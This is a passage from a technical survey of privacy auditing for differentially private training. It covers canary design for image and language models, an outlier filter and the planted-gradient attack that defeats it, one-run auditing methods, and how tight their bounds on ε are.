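The search favours images that a model learns if it trains on them and gets wrong if it doesn't. The resulting images are valid inputs, but they look like random shapes and patterns, not pictures that anyone would take. The search takes about 100 hours on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the images for other networks and other values of ε.

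Boglioni and colleagues added the images to the training data of larger networks, which they trained with DP-SGD at a proven ε of 8. They scored the canaries by the final model's loss and audited each model from a single training run. Single-run auditing gives low estimates for any canary, so the comparison between canaries is more informative than the values, which are averages over five runs.

| Canary | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | MNIST, from scratch | MNIST, fine-tuned |
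|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training images | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| ClipBKD | 0.27 | 0.84 | not tested | not tested |
| Images with the longest gradients | 0.97 | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Optimised through training | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 1.47 |

The optimised images beat the standard canaries in every column. At a proven ε of 1, their advantage mostly disappears, and every canary gives a value near zero.

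A reviewer suggested the method in the fourth row, which alters images until their gradients in a separately trained network are as long as possible. This simpler method works best on CIFAR-10, which suggests that short gradients account for much of the weakness of ordinary canaries. It transfers less reliably between networks. On a small vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the long-gradient images gave 0.21 and the optimised images 1.74.

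ClipBKD's poor performance contradicts the results of Modi and colleagues. Its inventors designed it to make one canary, but Boglioni and colleagues used it to make 1,000. They also say they used the top components of the data, whereas Modi and colleagues describe the method as using the smallest, so the two teams may have tested nearly opposite images.

### Choosing the initial weights

Annamalai and De Cristofaro changed the model's initial weights instead of the canary. They looked for weights at which ordinary records would produce small gradients and a blank image would stand out.

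To get the starting weights, they split each dataset in half and trained a model without privacy on one half. For MNIST this took five passes through the data. For CIFAR-10 they first trained on CIFAR-100, a related image dataset, and then on half of CIFAR-10. They then ran DP-SGD from these weights on the other half, which had 30,000 images for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10. Their results call this half the "full" dataset. Every step used every record, with 100 steps on MNIST, 200 on CIFAR-10, and C = 1. Each audit used 100 models trained with the blank image and 100 trained without it, and the table gives the averages of five audits.

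| Proven ε | MNIST, random weights | MNIST, chosen weights | CIFAR-10, random weights | CIFAR-10, chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

Their highest headline figures, 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, came from samples of 1,000 records. Cutting the samples to 100 records raised these figures only to 7.41 and 7.01.

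The number of models probably explains why the figures level off there. A proven ε of 10 corresponds to a μ of about 2. An ideal attack at that μ, with its threshold midway between the two worlds, is wrong 16% of the time. With 100 models per world, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on that error rate is about 25%, which lowers the reported ε to about 6.3. Choosing the best threshold on the same scores, as they did, raises ε by an amount that depends on chance. So the results on small samples are about as high as an audit of this size would produce even if the final model leaked as much as the proof allows. On the full CIFAR-10 set, the ε of 4.96 is low enough to suggest a real loss of power.

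On MNIST, as preliminary training increased from zero to five passes, the average norm of the clipped gradients at the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and the audited ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48. Every record enters every step, so the other records' gradients differ between runs only because the models differ. With less preliminary training, these gradients are larger and probably undo the canary's effect on the model's parameters sooner.

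Audits were tighter at clipping lengths of C = 0.1 and C = 1 than at C = 10, because the noise at C = 10 is ten times larger than at C = 1 but the blank image's gradient can't grow to match. The models were also less accurate at C = 10, reaching 85.6% on MNIST at a proven ε of 1, compared with 97.2% at C = 1.

To control the initial weights, an attacker must supply the model that the trainer starts from, as Feng and Tramèr's attacker does. This recipe also requires data very similar to the private data, since half of the original dataset went into the preliminary training. The initial weights are those of a model that already does the task well, so the recipe requires no sabotage. A trainer who fine-tunes a good public model on private data may create much the same conditions without an attacker, although public data would seldom match the private data so closely.

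Annamalai and De Cristofaro also audited a large image classifier, pretrained on public images, in which DP-SGD trained only the last layer. They used a ClipBKD record as the canary and 1,000 models. At a proven ε of 10, the audit gave 9.33 with chosen initial weights and 9.19 with random ones. The paper's introduction gives 8.30 and 7.69 for what appears to be the same experiment. Training one layer on fixed features is logistic regression, so the canary's gradient always follows the same features and the other records barely affect it. An input canary therefore behaves much like a gradient canary, and the choice of initial weights hardly matters.

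None of these audits sampled the batches at random. It is still unknown whether an input canary can come close to the proven ε when an ordinary network trains on sampled batches.

### Planting text in language models

To audit a language model, the auditor plants token sequences, called canaries, and usually scores them by the probability the fine-tuned model assigns them. Panda et al. (2025) designed canaries for such audits in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, their attack detected 49.6% of the canaries at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% for the earlier approach. For a model trained at a proven ε of 4, the audit gave an ε of about 1. The adversary needed no comparison models, planted gradients or intermediate models.

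*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports audits of GPT-2 small after private fine-tuning on the Enron emails, with a proven ε of 4 or 8. The audited ε was mostly above 1 when DP-SGD updated all the weights, but not always above 1 under LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In auditing Gemma 2, Steinke and colleagues used tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

Canaries made of random tokens are unlike anything in real data, but they can be too strange for a model to learn. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes canaries meant to be unusual but easier to learn. A pretrained model wrote plausible company emails at a raised sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The auditor needs to know only the general format of the private data and can read every canary without exposing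 anyone.

They planted 3,000 such texts in the Enron data, kept another 3,000 out, and scored each by the rise in its log-probability between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. Without DP-SGD, and with each planted text repeated ten times, the attack perfectly separated planted from held-out high-temperature texts in a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. The best temperature depends on how much fine-tuning can change the model. In LoRA, the rank sets the number of added weights, and the best temperature for a smaller Gemma 3 model was 0.8 to 1.0 at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. Random tokens were among the weakest canaries except when fine-tuning updated all the weights.

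Mitchell and colleagues also tested an adversary with less than query access, where the trainer keeps the model and releases only text it generated. They fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 generated emails and used it to score the original canaries. This attack was much weaker than one on the original fine-tuned model, but it still recovered the endings of some canaries.

Their test with DP-SGD used a noise multiplier of only 1/256. Over about 2,700 steps the proof gives a μ of roughly 13,000, or 572 if each record enters exactly five batches, so the guarantee is worthless. Even so, every standard canary gave an estimated μ below 1.35. Only the high-temperature texts exceeded that value, which corresponds to detecting 75% of canaries with a false positive rate of 25%. (The paper equates this threshold with an ε of ln 3, or 1.1, which is the logarithmic bound. On a Gaussian curve, a μ of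 1.35 means an ε of about 6.2 at δ = 0.00001.)

The noise is very unlikely to have hidden the standard canaries from a strong adversary. If the losses were linear, a planted gradient would shift the final weights by about 5C, while the accumulated noise in that direction would be about 0.2C. An adversary with the final weights would be wrong in only about 1% of runs, mostly because the canary happened never to enter a batch or the noise was unusually large.

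### A filter that removes the canaries

Records that make good canaries are unusual, so a trainer can look for them. Modi and colleagues built a filter that scores each record by the largest entry of its gradient. After every pass through the data, the filter permanently drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

The filter leaves the proven ε unchanged. Suppose a dataset has four records with scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the filter drops the top two, leaving the 5 and the 3. If a canary with a score of 8 is added, the filter drops the 9 and the 8, leaving the 7, the 5 and the 3. The two filtered datasets still differ by exactly one record, but it is now the 7 instead of the canary. If the canary had scored 6, it would have stayed, and the filter would have dropped the 9 and the 7 from both datasets.

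This requires each record's score to depend only on that record and the models trained so far. If the filter compared records with the average gradient of the dataset, adding the canary would change every score and might change many of the removals. DP-SGD's proof bounds the privacy loss of each step separately, so it still holds if the pair of datasets changes between steps, as long as they remain neighbours. Training must also treat all records alike, whatever their order.

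With the filter on, the ClipBKD audit fell from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.46 to 0 on MNIST. The audit using adversarial images fell to 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on MNIST. The audit using mislabelled images fell to 0 on CIFAR-10 but only to 0.69 on MNIST. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points or less in 24 of 25 settings. In the remaining setting, the Purchase network at a proven ε of 10, it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

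The zeros are less exact than they look. For a blank image on CIFAR-10 with the filter on, the paper's experiments gave 0, 0.36 and 0.43 for what appears to be the same setting. Under the strict method, which uses separate models to set the threshold, many of the unfiltered audits also gave zero, so those cases can't show an improvement from the filter.

Planted groups of gradients defeated the filter on MNIST. The attacker inserted 500 gradients of size 1 in one weight and 600 gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. Each group pushes with a total force of 500, so together they cancel. The filter drops five records per class in each of 100 passes, or 500 in all, and the attacker chose the sizes so that it would remove the first group and leave the second pushing alone. The group ε, which compares training with and without all the planted gradients, was 4.43 without the filter and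 27.26 with it. (The paper's text calls the first figure near zero, but its table gives 4.43.)

A group ε of 27.26 doesn't contradict a proven ε of 10, because the guarantee for many records together is much weaker than the guarantee for one. The figure is also about the highest the Gaussian method can return from 200 models per world, so the attack made no errors and the true value could be larger.

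The attack requires someone who can plant gradients and knows the filter's settings. When Modi and colleagues planted groups of only 10 and 5, the filter removed both and the audit gave zero. They also tried to reproduce the cancellation with planted records in a one-layer network, where a record's gradient follows its input, but failed because they couldn't control the gradients' lengths during training.

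### What a near-zero audit means

An audit of the filtered training measures whether the tested attacks can still detect the tested records. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the audited ε is not a formal guarantee and that new attacks can only raise it. They think either the filtered training leaks less than the theory predicts or auditors need better tests.

Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr argued in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024) that such evaluations can make a defence look stronger than it is. One defence they broke was HAMP, which trains a model to be less confident and scrambles its confidence scores when it answers. Their attack ignores the scores and records whether the model predicts the right label for each of 18 shifted and flipped versions of the target image. Modi and colleagues repeated the attack and detected 28.5% of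 mislabelled canaries in a model protected by HAMP, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Against the filter, without DP-SGD noise, the same attack detected 0.95%.

This shows that the filter does more than hide confidence, but the attack wasn't designed against it. The only image that Modi and colleagues optimised to evade the filter was a weak test of it. Differentiating through the training was too hard, so they reduced the model's loss on the image at its initial weights and penalised large gradients. At best, the filter caught the image after about 17 passes out of 100 instead of 6. The optimised image was also a worse canary, giving 1.96 without the filter, compared with 2.45 for the image they started from. An attacker could combine the metagradient search with a penalty for being caught, which nobody seems to have tried.

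A near-zero result for the canary also gives little information about the records that survive the filter. Removing the most exposed records can make others more exposed, which is known as the privacy onion effect. To check for this, Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST, half with a blank canary, and looked at the loss on every other training record. None of these losses gave an ε close to the canary's original value. But all of those records were in all 1,000 training sets, so the test measures whether another record's loss reveals the canary, not whether an adversary can detect that record's own presence. A proper check would leave some of the surviving records out of some training sets and test for the presence of each one.

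Part of the filter's protection comes from not learning from unusual people. In a version of MNIST with a rare colour in each class, the filter removed every rare-colour record when that colour made up 0.5% of the class, but only about 1% of the other records. When the rare colour made up 25% of the class, the filter removed 3% to 4% of the rare records and still about 1% of the others. Without the filter, a canary in the rare colour gave an ε of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for one in the common colour, so the filter was removing the records most at risk.

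The filtered training uses the same noise as before and has the same proven ε of 10. A trainer who reported the audited value instead would be like someone who tested the nearly noiseless language model with only standard canaries.

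## Auditing with a single training run

The usual audit of a final model gets one score from each training run, so it needs hundreds or thousands of runs. Few trainers could afford that for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many scores from one run by planting many canaries in it and flipping a coin for each. (Their paper on the linear-loss estimate, with further co-authors, came a year later.)

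### Guessing coin flips

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether it joins the training set. All other records join it anyway.
2. Train one model.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how far the model's loss on it fell during training.
4. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses, v, out of the r guesses made.

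The canaries all influence the same model, so the auditor can't simply treat them as m independent runs. The coin flips get around this. Suppose δ is 0. Before seeing the model, the auditor gives each canary even odds of being in. Whatever the other coins show, any model is at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. By Bayes' rule, nobody can then be more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure of any one flip, even after learning the others. The chance of v or more correct guesses is therefore limited by

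Pr[at least v correct] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

The lower bound on ε is the largest value at which the right-hand side is still no more than 5%.

Suppose the auditor plants 1,000 canaries, guesses about 100 of them and gets 90 right. If ε were 1, each guess would be right at most 73% of the time, and 90 correct guesses would happen about 3 times in 100,000. If ε were 1.63, the limit per guess would be about 84%, and the chance would reach 5%. The audit therefore shows that ε is at least about 1.6. (An accuracy of exactly 90% corresponds to ln 9, or 2.2, and the rest is the allowance for luck.)

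A positive δ adds a term to the right-hand side that grows with mδ. At δ = 0.00001 it changes this example by less than 0.01, but it matters when there are many canaries. The guarantee allows training to expose a record outright once in 100,000 times, and the definition allows those failures to fall in the same run. With 100,000 canaries, one run in 20 could expose 20 of them, so an auditor with only one run must allow for the chance that it is one of those runs.

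Steinke and colleagues show how far the audit's bound falls below the true ε in the earlier worked example, a Gaussian with μ = 1 and a true ε of 4.38. With 100,000 canaries, the best choice of r is 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 are correct, and the bound is 2.675. That accuracy of 95.3% corresponds to an ε of 3.0, which sampling error lowers to about 2.8 and the allowance for δ lowers to 2.675. The largest loss is the drop from 4.38 to 3.0. An ε of 4.38 would need 98.8% accuracy, which only the most extreme scores can provide, and those are too few to give strong evidence.

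The method's bound is much closer to the true ε for a mechanism that reports each coin truthfully with a fixed probability. At ε = 4, which allows at most 98.2% accuracy, 10,000 guesses give a bound of 3.87.

One-run audits depend on records being included in the training set at random. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) identifies this as the key statistical assumption behind both repeated and one-run audits, and proposes a method that does not need it. Without random inclusion, existing differences between the included and excluded records might look like evidence that the model reveals its training data.

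### Results with all the models and with only the last

Steinke and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 gradient canaries, each concentrated in a different weight. The model reached 76% accuracy at a proven ε of 8, compared with 78% without the canaries. When the auditor could see every intermediate model, the lower bounds on ε were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proven values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Adding more ordinary training data did not change the results.

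To audit with access to only the final model, they planted images (canaries) and scored each one by how much its loss fell. As the number of canaries grew, the bound rose and then fell, which they attribute to the model being unable to memorise them all. Extra training data weakened the audit considerably. *Detectability without Interference*, a later one-run audit of this kind, used designed canaries and reported average bounds below 1 on CIFAR-10 at a proven ε of 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs. At a proven ε of 1, the bounds were close to zero.

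Hiding the intermediate models doesn't explain the difference between 3.5 and these figures. The full-access score is the sum of the canary's projections over the steps, so for a gradient canary, an adversary with only the initial and final weights could compute the same sum and reach the same 3.5. The intermediate models would help this attack only if the canary were a real record, whose gradient changes as the model learns.

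The two audits differ in what the auditor plants and how the auditor scores it. Planted images have the same weaknesses as in audits with many runs, and a single run adds two difficulties.

Some images are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. An auditor can account for this by comparing a canary's loss with its usual loss when left out, but that takes many training runs. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) instead audits the final model of a single run, using a regression to set a separate threshold for each record.

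The canaries also interfere with one another, because the auditor doesn't know which of the others were included in training. The audits with gradient canaries prevent this by giving each canary its own weight. Image canaries can't be separated this way, because each one produces gradients in many of the same weights.

Modi and colleagues also ran a one-run audit against their outlier filter, using 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. The filter removed about 75% of them, and the bound fell substantially. Like Steinke and colleagues, they tried every combination of "in" and "out" guesses and reported the highest bound. As with the reused threshold, this makes the true confidence lower than the stated 95%.

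### Random canaries in federated learning

Andrew and colleagues developed their one-run method for federated learning, where training can take weeks and the auditor may know nothing about the data. Their canaries are fake participants. Each one draws a random direction and sends an update of length C in that direction in every round it joins.

As in Cebere and colleagues' audits, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any unrelated vector. The cosine between the two is close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. The word-prediction model in the main experiment has 4.1 million weights, so the standard deviation is about 0.0005. The auditor therefore knows how a left-out canary would score without leaving any out.

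For a single noisy sum, the method recovers μ. An included canary adds C along its own direction, and the whole sum has length of about σC√d, nearly all of it noise. The cosine between the canary and the sum therefore averages 1/(σ√d). Dividing by the cosine's standard deviation, 1/√d, gives 1/σ, which is the μ of one Gaussian step. Andrew and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true ε as d grows, provided the sum of the real updates is short compared with the noise. In simulations with a million weights and a true ε of 3, the estimates averaged 2.96 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

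This idea has two versions for whole training runs. The final-model version computes each canary's cosine with the final weights, fits a Gaussian to 1,000 of these cosines, and compares it with the known Gaussian for left-out canaries. The all-rounds version uses each canary's largest cosine with any round's update. The distribution of that maximum depends on the run, so this version needs another 1,000 canaries that are left out of training.

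The table gives their estimates for the word-prediction model, where each participant joined one of 2,048 rounds. The last column gives the ε the final model would have if the losses were linear, calculated from μ = 1/(σ√2048) at their δ of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. This calculation ignores the momentum they used.

| Noise multiplier | Proven ε | Estimate, all rounds | Estimate, final model | Final model, linear losses |
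|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 45,800 | 4.60 | No limit |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

Neither estimate is a formal bound, as Andrew and colleagues acknowledge. The all-rounds estimate of 382 is above the proven limit of 300, so it can't be a lower bound. The final-model estimate of 4.60 without noise can't be an upper bound, since training without noise has no finite ε. Even without noise, the cosine test is uncertain, because the real updates overlap a little with each canary by chance. An adversary who knew the other participants' data could subtract that overlap.

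The final-model estimates are still informative. They are close to the linear-loss values, which suggests that they are low because noise from the other 2,047 rounds masks the one round that includes the record, not because the auditor had only one run. The estimate also rises sharply when a canary takes part two, four or eight times, as the linear formula predicts.

The drop from 30 to 2.7 in the all-rounds column has a different cause. The proven value assumes that the adversary knows which round the participant joined, but the attack has to search all 2,048. At σ = 0.2317, the canary stands about 4.3 standard deviations above the noise in its round, while the largest value from noise alone across all rounds is typically about 3.5 standard deviations.

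Andrew and colleagues also used error rates and confidence intervals to turn the cosines into lower bounds at a stated 95% confidence. For the final model, the bounds were 1.11, 0.69 and 0.31 at the three noise levels. Their calculation treats canaries from the same run as independent trials, an assumption that Steinke and colleagues' proof avoids.

### Testing a whole trade-off curve

The original one-run bound uses only ε and δ, so it must hold for every mechanism that satisfies them, including one whose failures all occur in a single run. In 2025, Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri narrowed this set of mechanisms by testing a whole trade-off curve. The auditor assumes, for example, that training has a Gaussian curve with a certain μ, calculates how many correct guesses that curve allows, and rejects it if more guesses are correct. The largest rejected μ then gives an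 ε. In one version of their audit, the auditor trains on one canary from each group of K and guesses which one it was.

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, found a further loss in the treatment of abstentions. An auditor who releases only the most confident guesses is selecting the extremes of a large sample, which should be more accurate than typical guesses. The theory of order statistics, which describes the largest values in a sample, can be used to calculate how accurate these guesses should be under an assumed curve.

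In the example with μ = 1, a Gaussian curve implies that the 1,510 most confident guesses out of 100,000 should be about 95% accurate, and 1,439 of them were correct. If we allow for sampling error and treat the guesses as independent, this result rules out any μ below about 0.95. That corresponds to an ε of about 4.1, compared with 2.675 from the original bound and a true value of 4.38.

Xiang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require the guesses to be independent, and report tight audits of the Gaussian mechanism with and without random sampling. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, treated the coin flips as a message sent through a noisy channel, but its tight results hold only for independent guesses.

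Agrawal and colleagues use the canaries' scores instead of guesses, because a guess records only which side of a threshold a canary fell on, not how far apart the two groups lie. The auditor estimates the mean and variance of each group, allows for sampling error in all four numbers, and computes ε for the two Gaussians. With 5,000 gradient canaries and a proven ε of 8, this gave a bound of 6.65, compared with 4.70 from the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.33 from the original method. With only 100 canaries, it gave a tighter bound than the older methods did with nearly 2,500.

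*The Hitchhiker's Guide* had judged in 2025 that efficient and tight audits of DP-SGD were still a long way off, even for strong adversaries. The result of 6.65 out of 8 for planted gradients comes much closer to that goal.

The newer methods rely on an assumption about the curve. The assumption is sound for these gradient canaries, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores of included canaries closely matched the predicted Gaussian. With planted images and access to only the final model, the newer methods can overstate ε, just as the Gaussian fit can. The original bound avoids this error because it doesn't rely on the assumption, but it is the loosest of the three.

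Their result also helps explain why gradient canaries did well in Cebere and colleagues' audits of the final model but poorly in the linear-loss experiments. If the real data had pushed displaced weights back during a long training run, the included canaries would have scored below the prediction, but they did not in a run of 2,500 steps on the same kind of network. This makes the training recipe a less likely explanation for the difference, and the failure to subtract the initial weights a more likely one.

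### The cost of one run and the cost of hiding

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) identifies three reasons why a one-run audit based on guessing can miss leakage. For each, it gives an example of an algorithm that provides no privacy but whose leakage the audit would barely detect.

A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record exposes that person completely, but an auditor who needs many correct guesses learns about only one record. If a mechanism publishes the whole dataset once in 1,000 runs and otherwise nothing, the auditor's single run will almost certainly show nothing. A third mechanism publishes only whether the number of ones among many secret bits is odd or even. Differential privacy allows for an adversary who knows all the bits but one and can therefore work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them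 learns nothing about any individual bit.

They prove that, as the number of canaries grows, the one-run bound approaches the true ε only if the number of canaries whose privacy loss is close to ε also grows without limit. They tested DP-SGD on a model with 1,000 weights trained for 100 steps, with a proven ε of 2 and an adversary who saw every intermediate model. With one gradient canary per weight and 100 guesses, the bound averaged 0.49. Using eight canaries per weight raised it to 0.62, because having more extreme scores to choose from outweighed the interference between canaries that shared a weight. Since no intermediate model was hidden, the whole shortfall comes from the one-run method and its small number of guesses.

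Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the guesser the true answer after each guess, so that earlier canaries stop interfering with later ones. In a single training step, the bound with this feedback kept rising as they added canaries to each weight, while the ordinary bound fell beyond five canaries per weight.

The two kinds of loss can be separated for the run that Agrawal and colleagues audited. The second row below repeats the earlier figure for a perfect measurement of the canaries' totals. If the learning rate is constant and there is no momentum, the initial and final weights reveal at most those totals.

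| Stage | ε | Source of the loss since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, with all models visible | 8 | |
| Totals over the run, measured perfectly | About 7.5 | Hiding the separate steps |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 6.65 | Sampling error with 5,000 canaries |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 4.70 | Guesses in place of scores |
| Steinke and colleagues | 3.33 | Only ε and δ in place of a whole curve |

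Hiding the intermediate models lowers this auditor's result by about 0.5, and the statistical limits of using a single run lower it by between 0.9 and 4.2. At lower noise, hiding the models would have a larger effect.

When the canaries are planted images, extra training runs raise the bound much less. Boglioni and colleagues' best one-run bound for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 is 0.97, not far below the 1.6 that Nasr and colleagues reached with thousands of runs and a weaker kind of canary.
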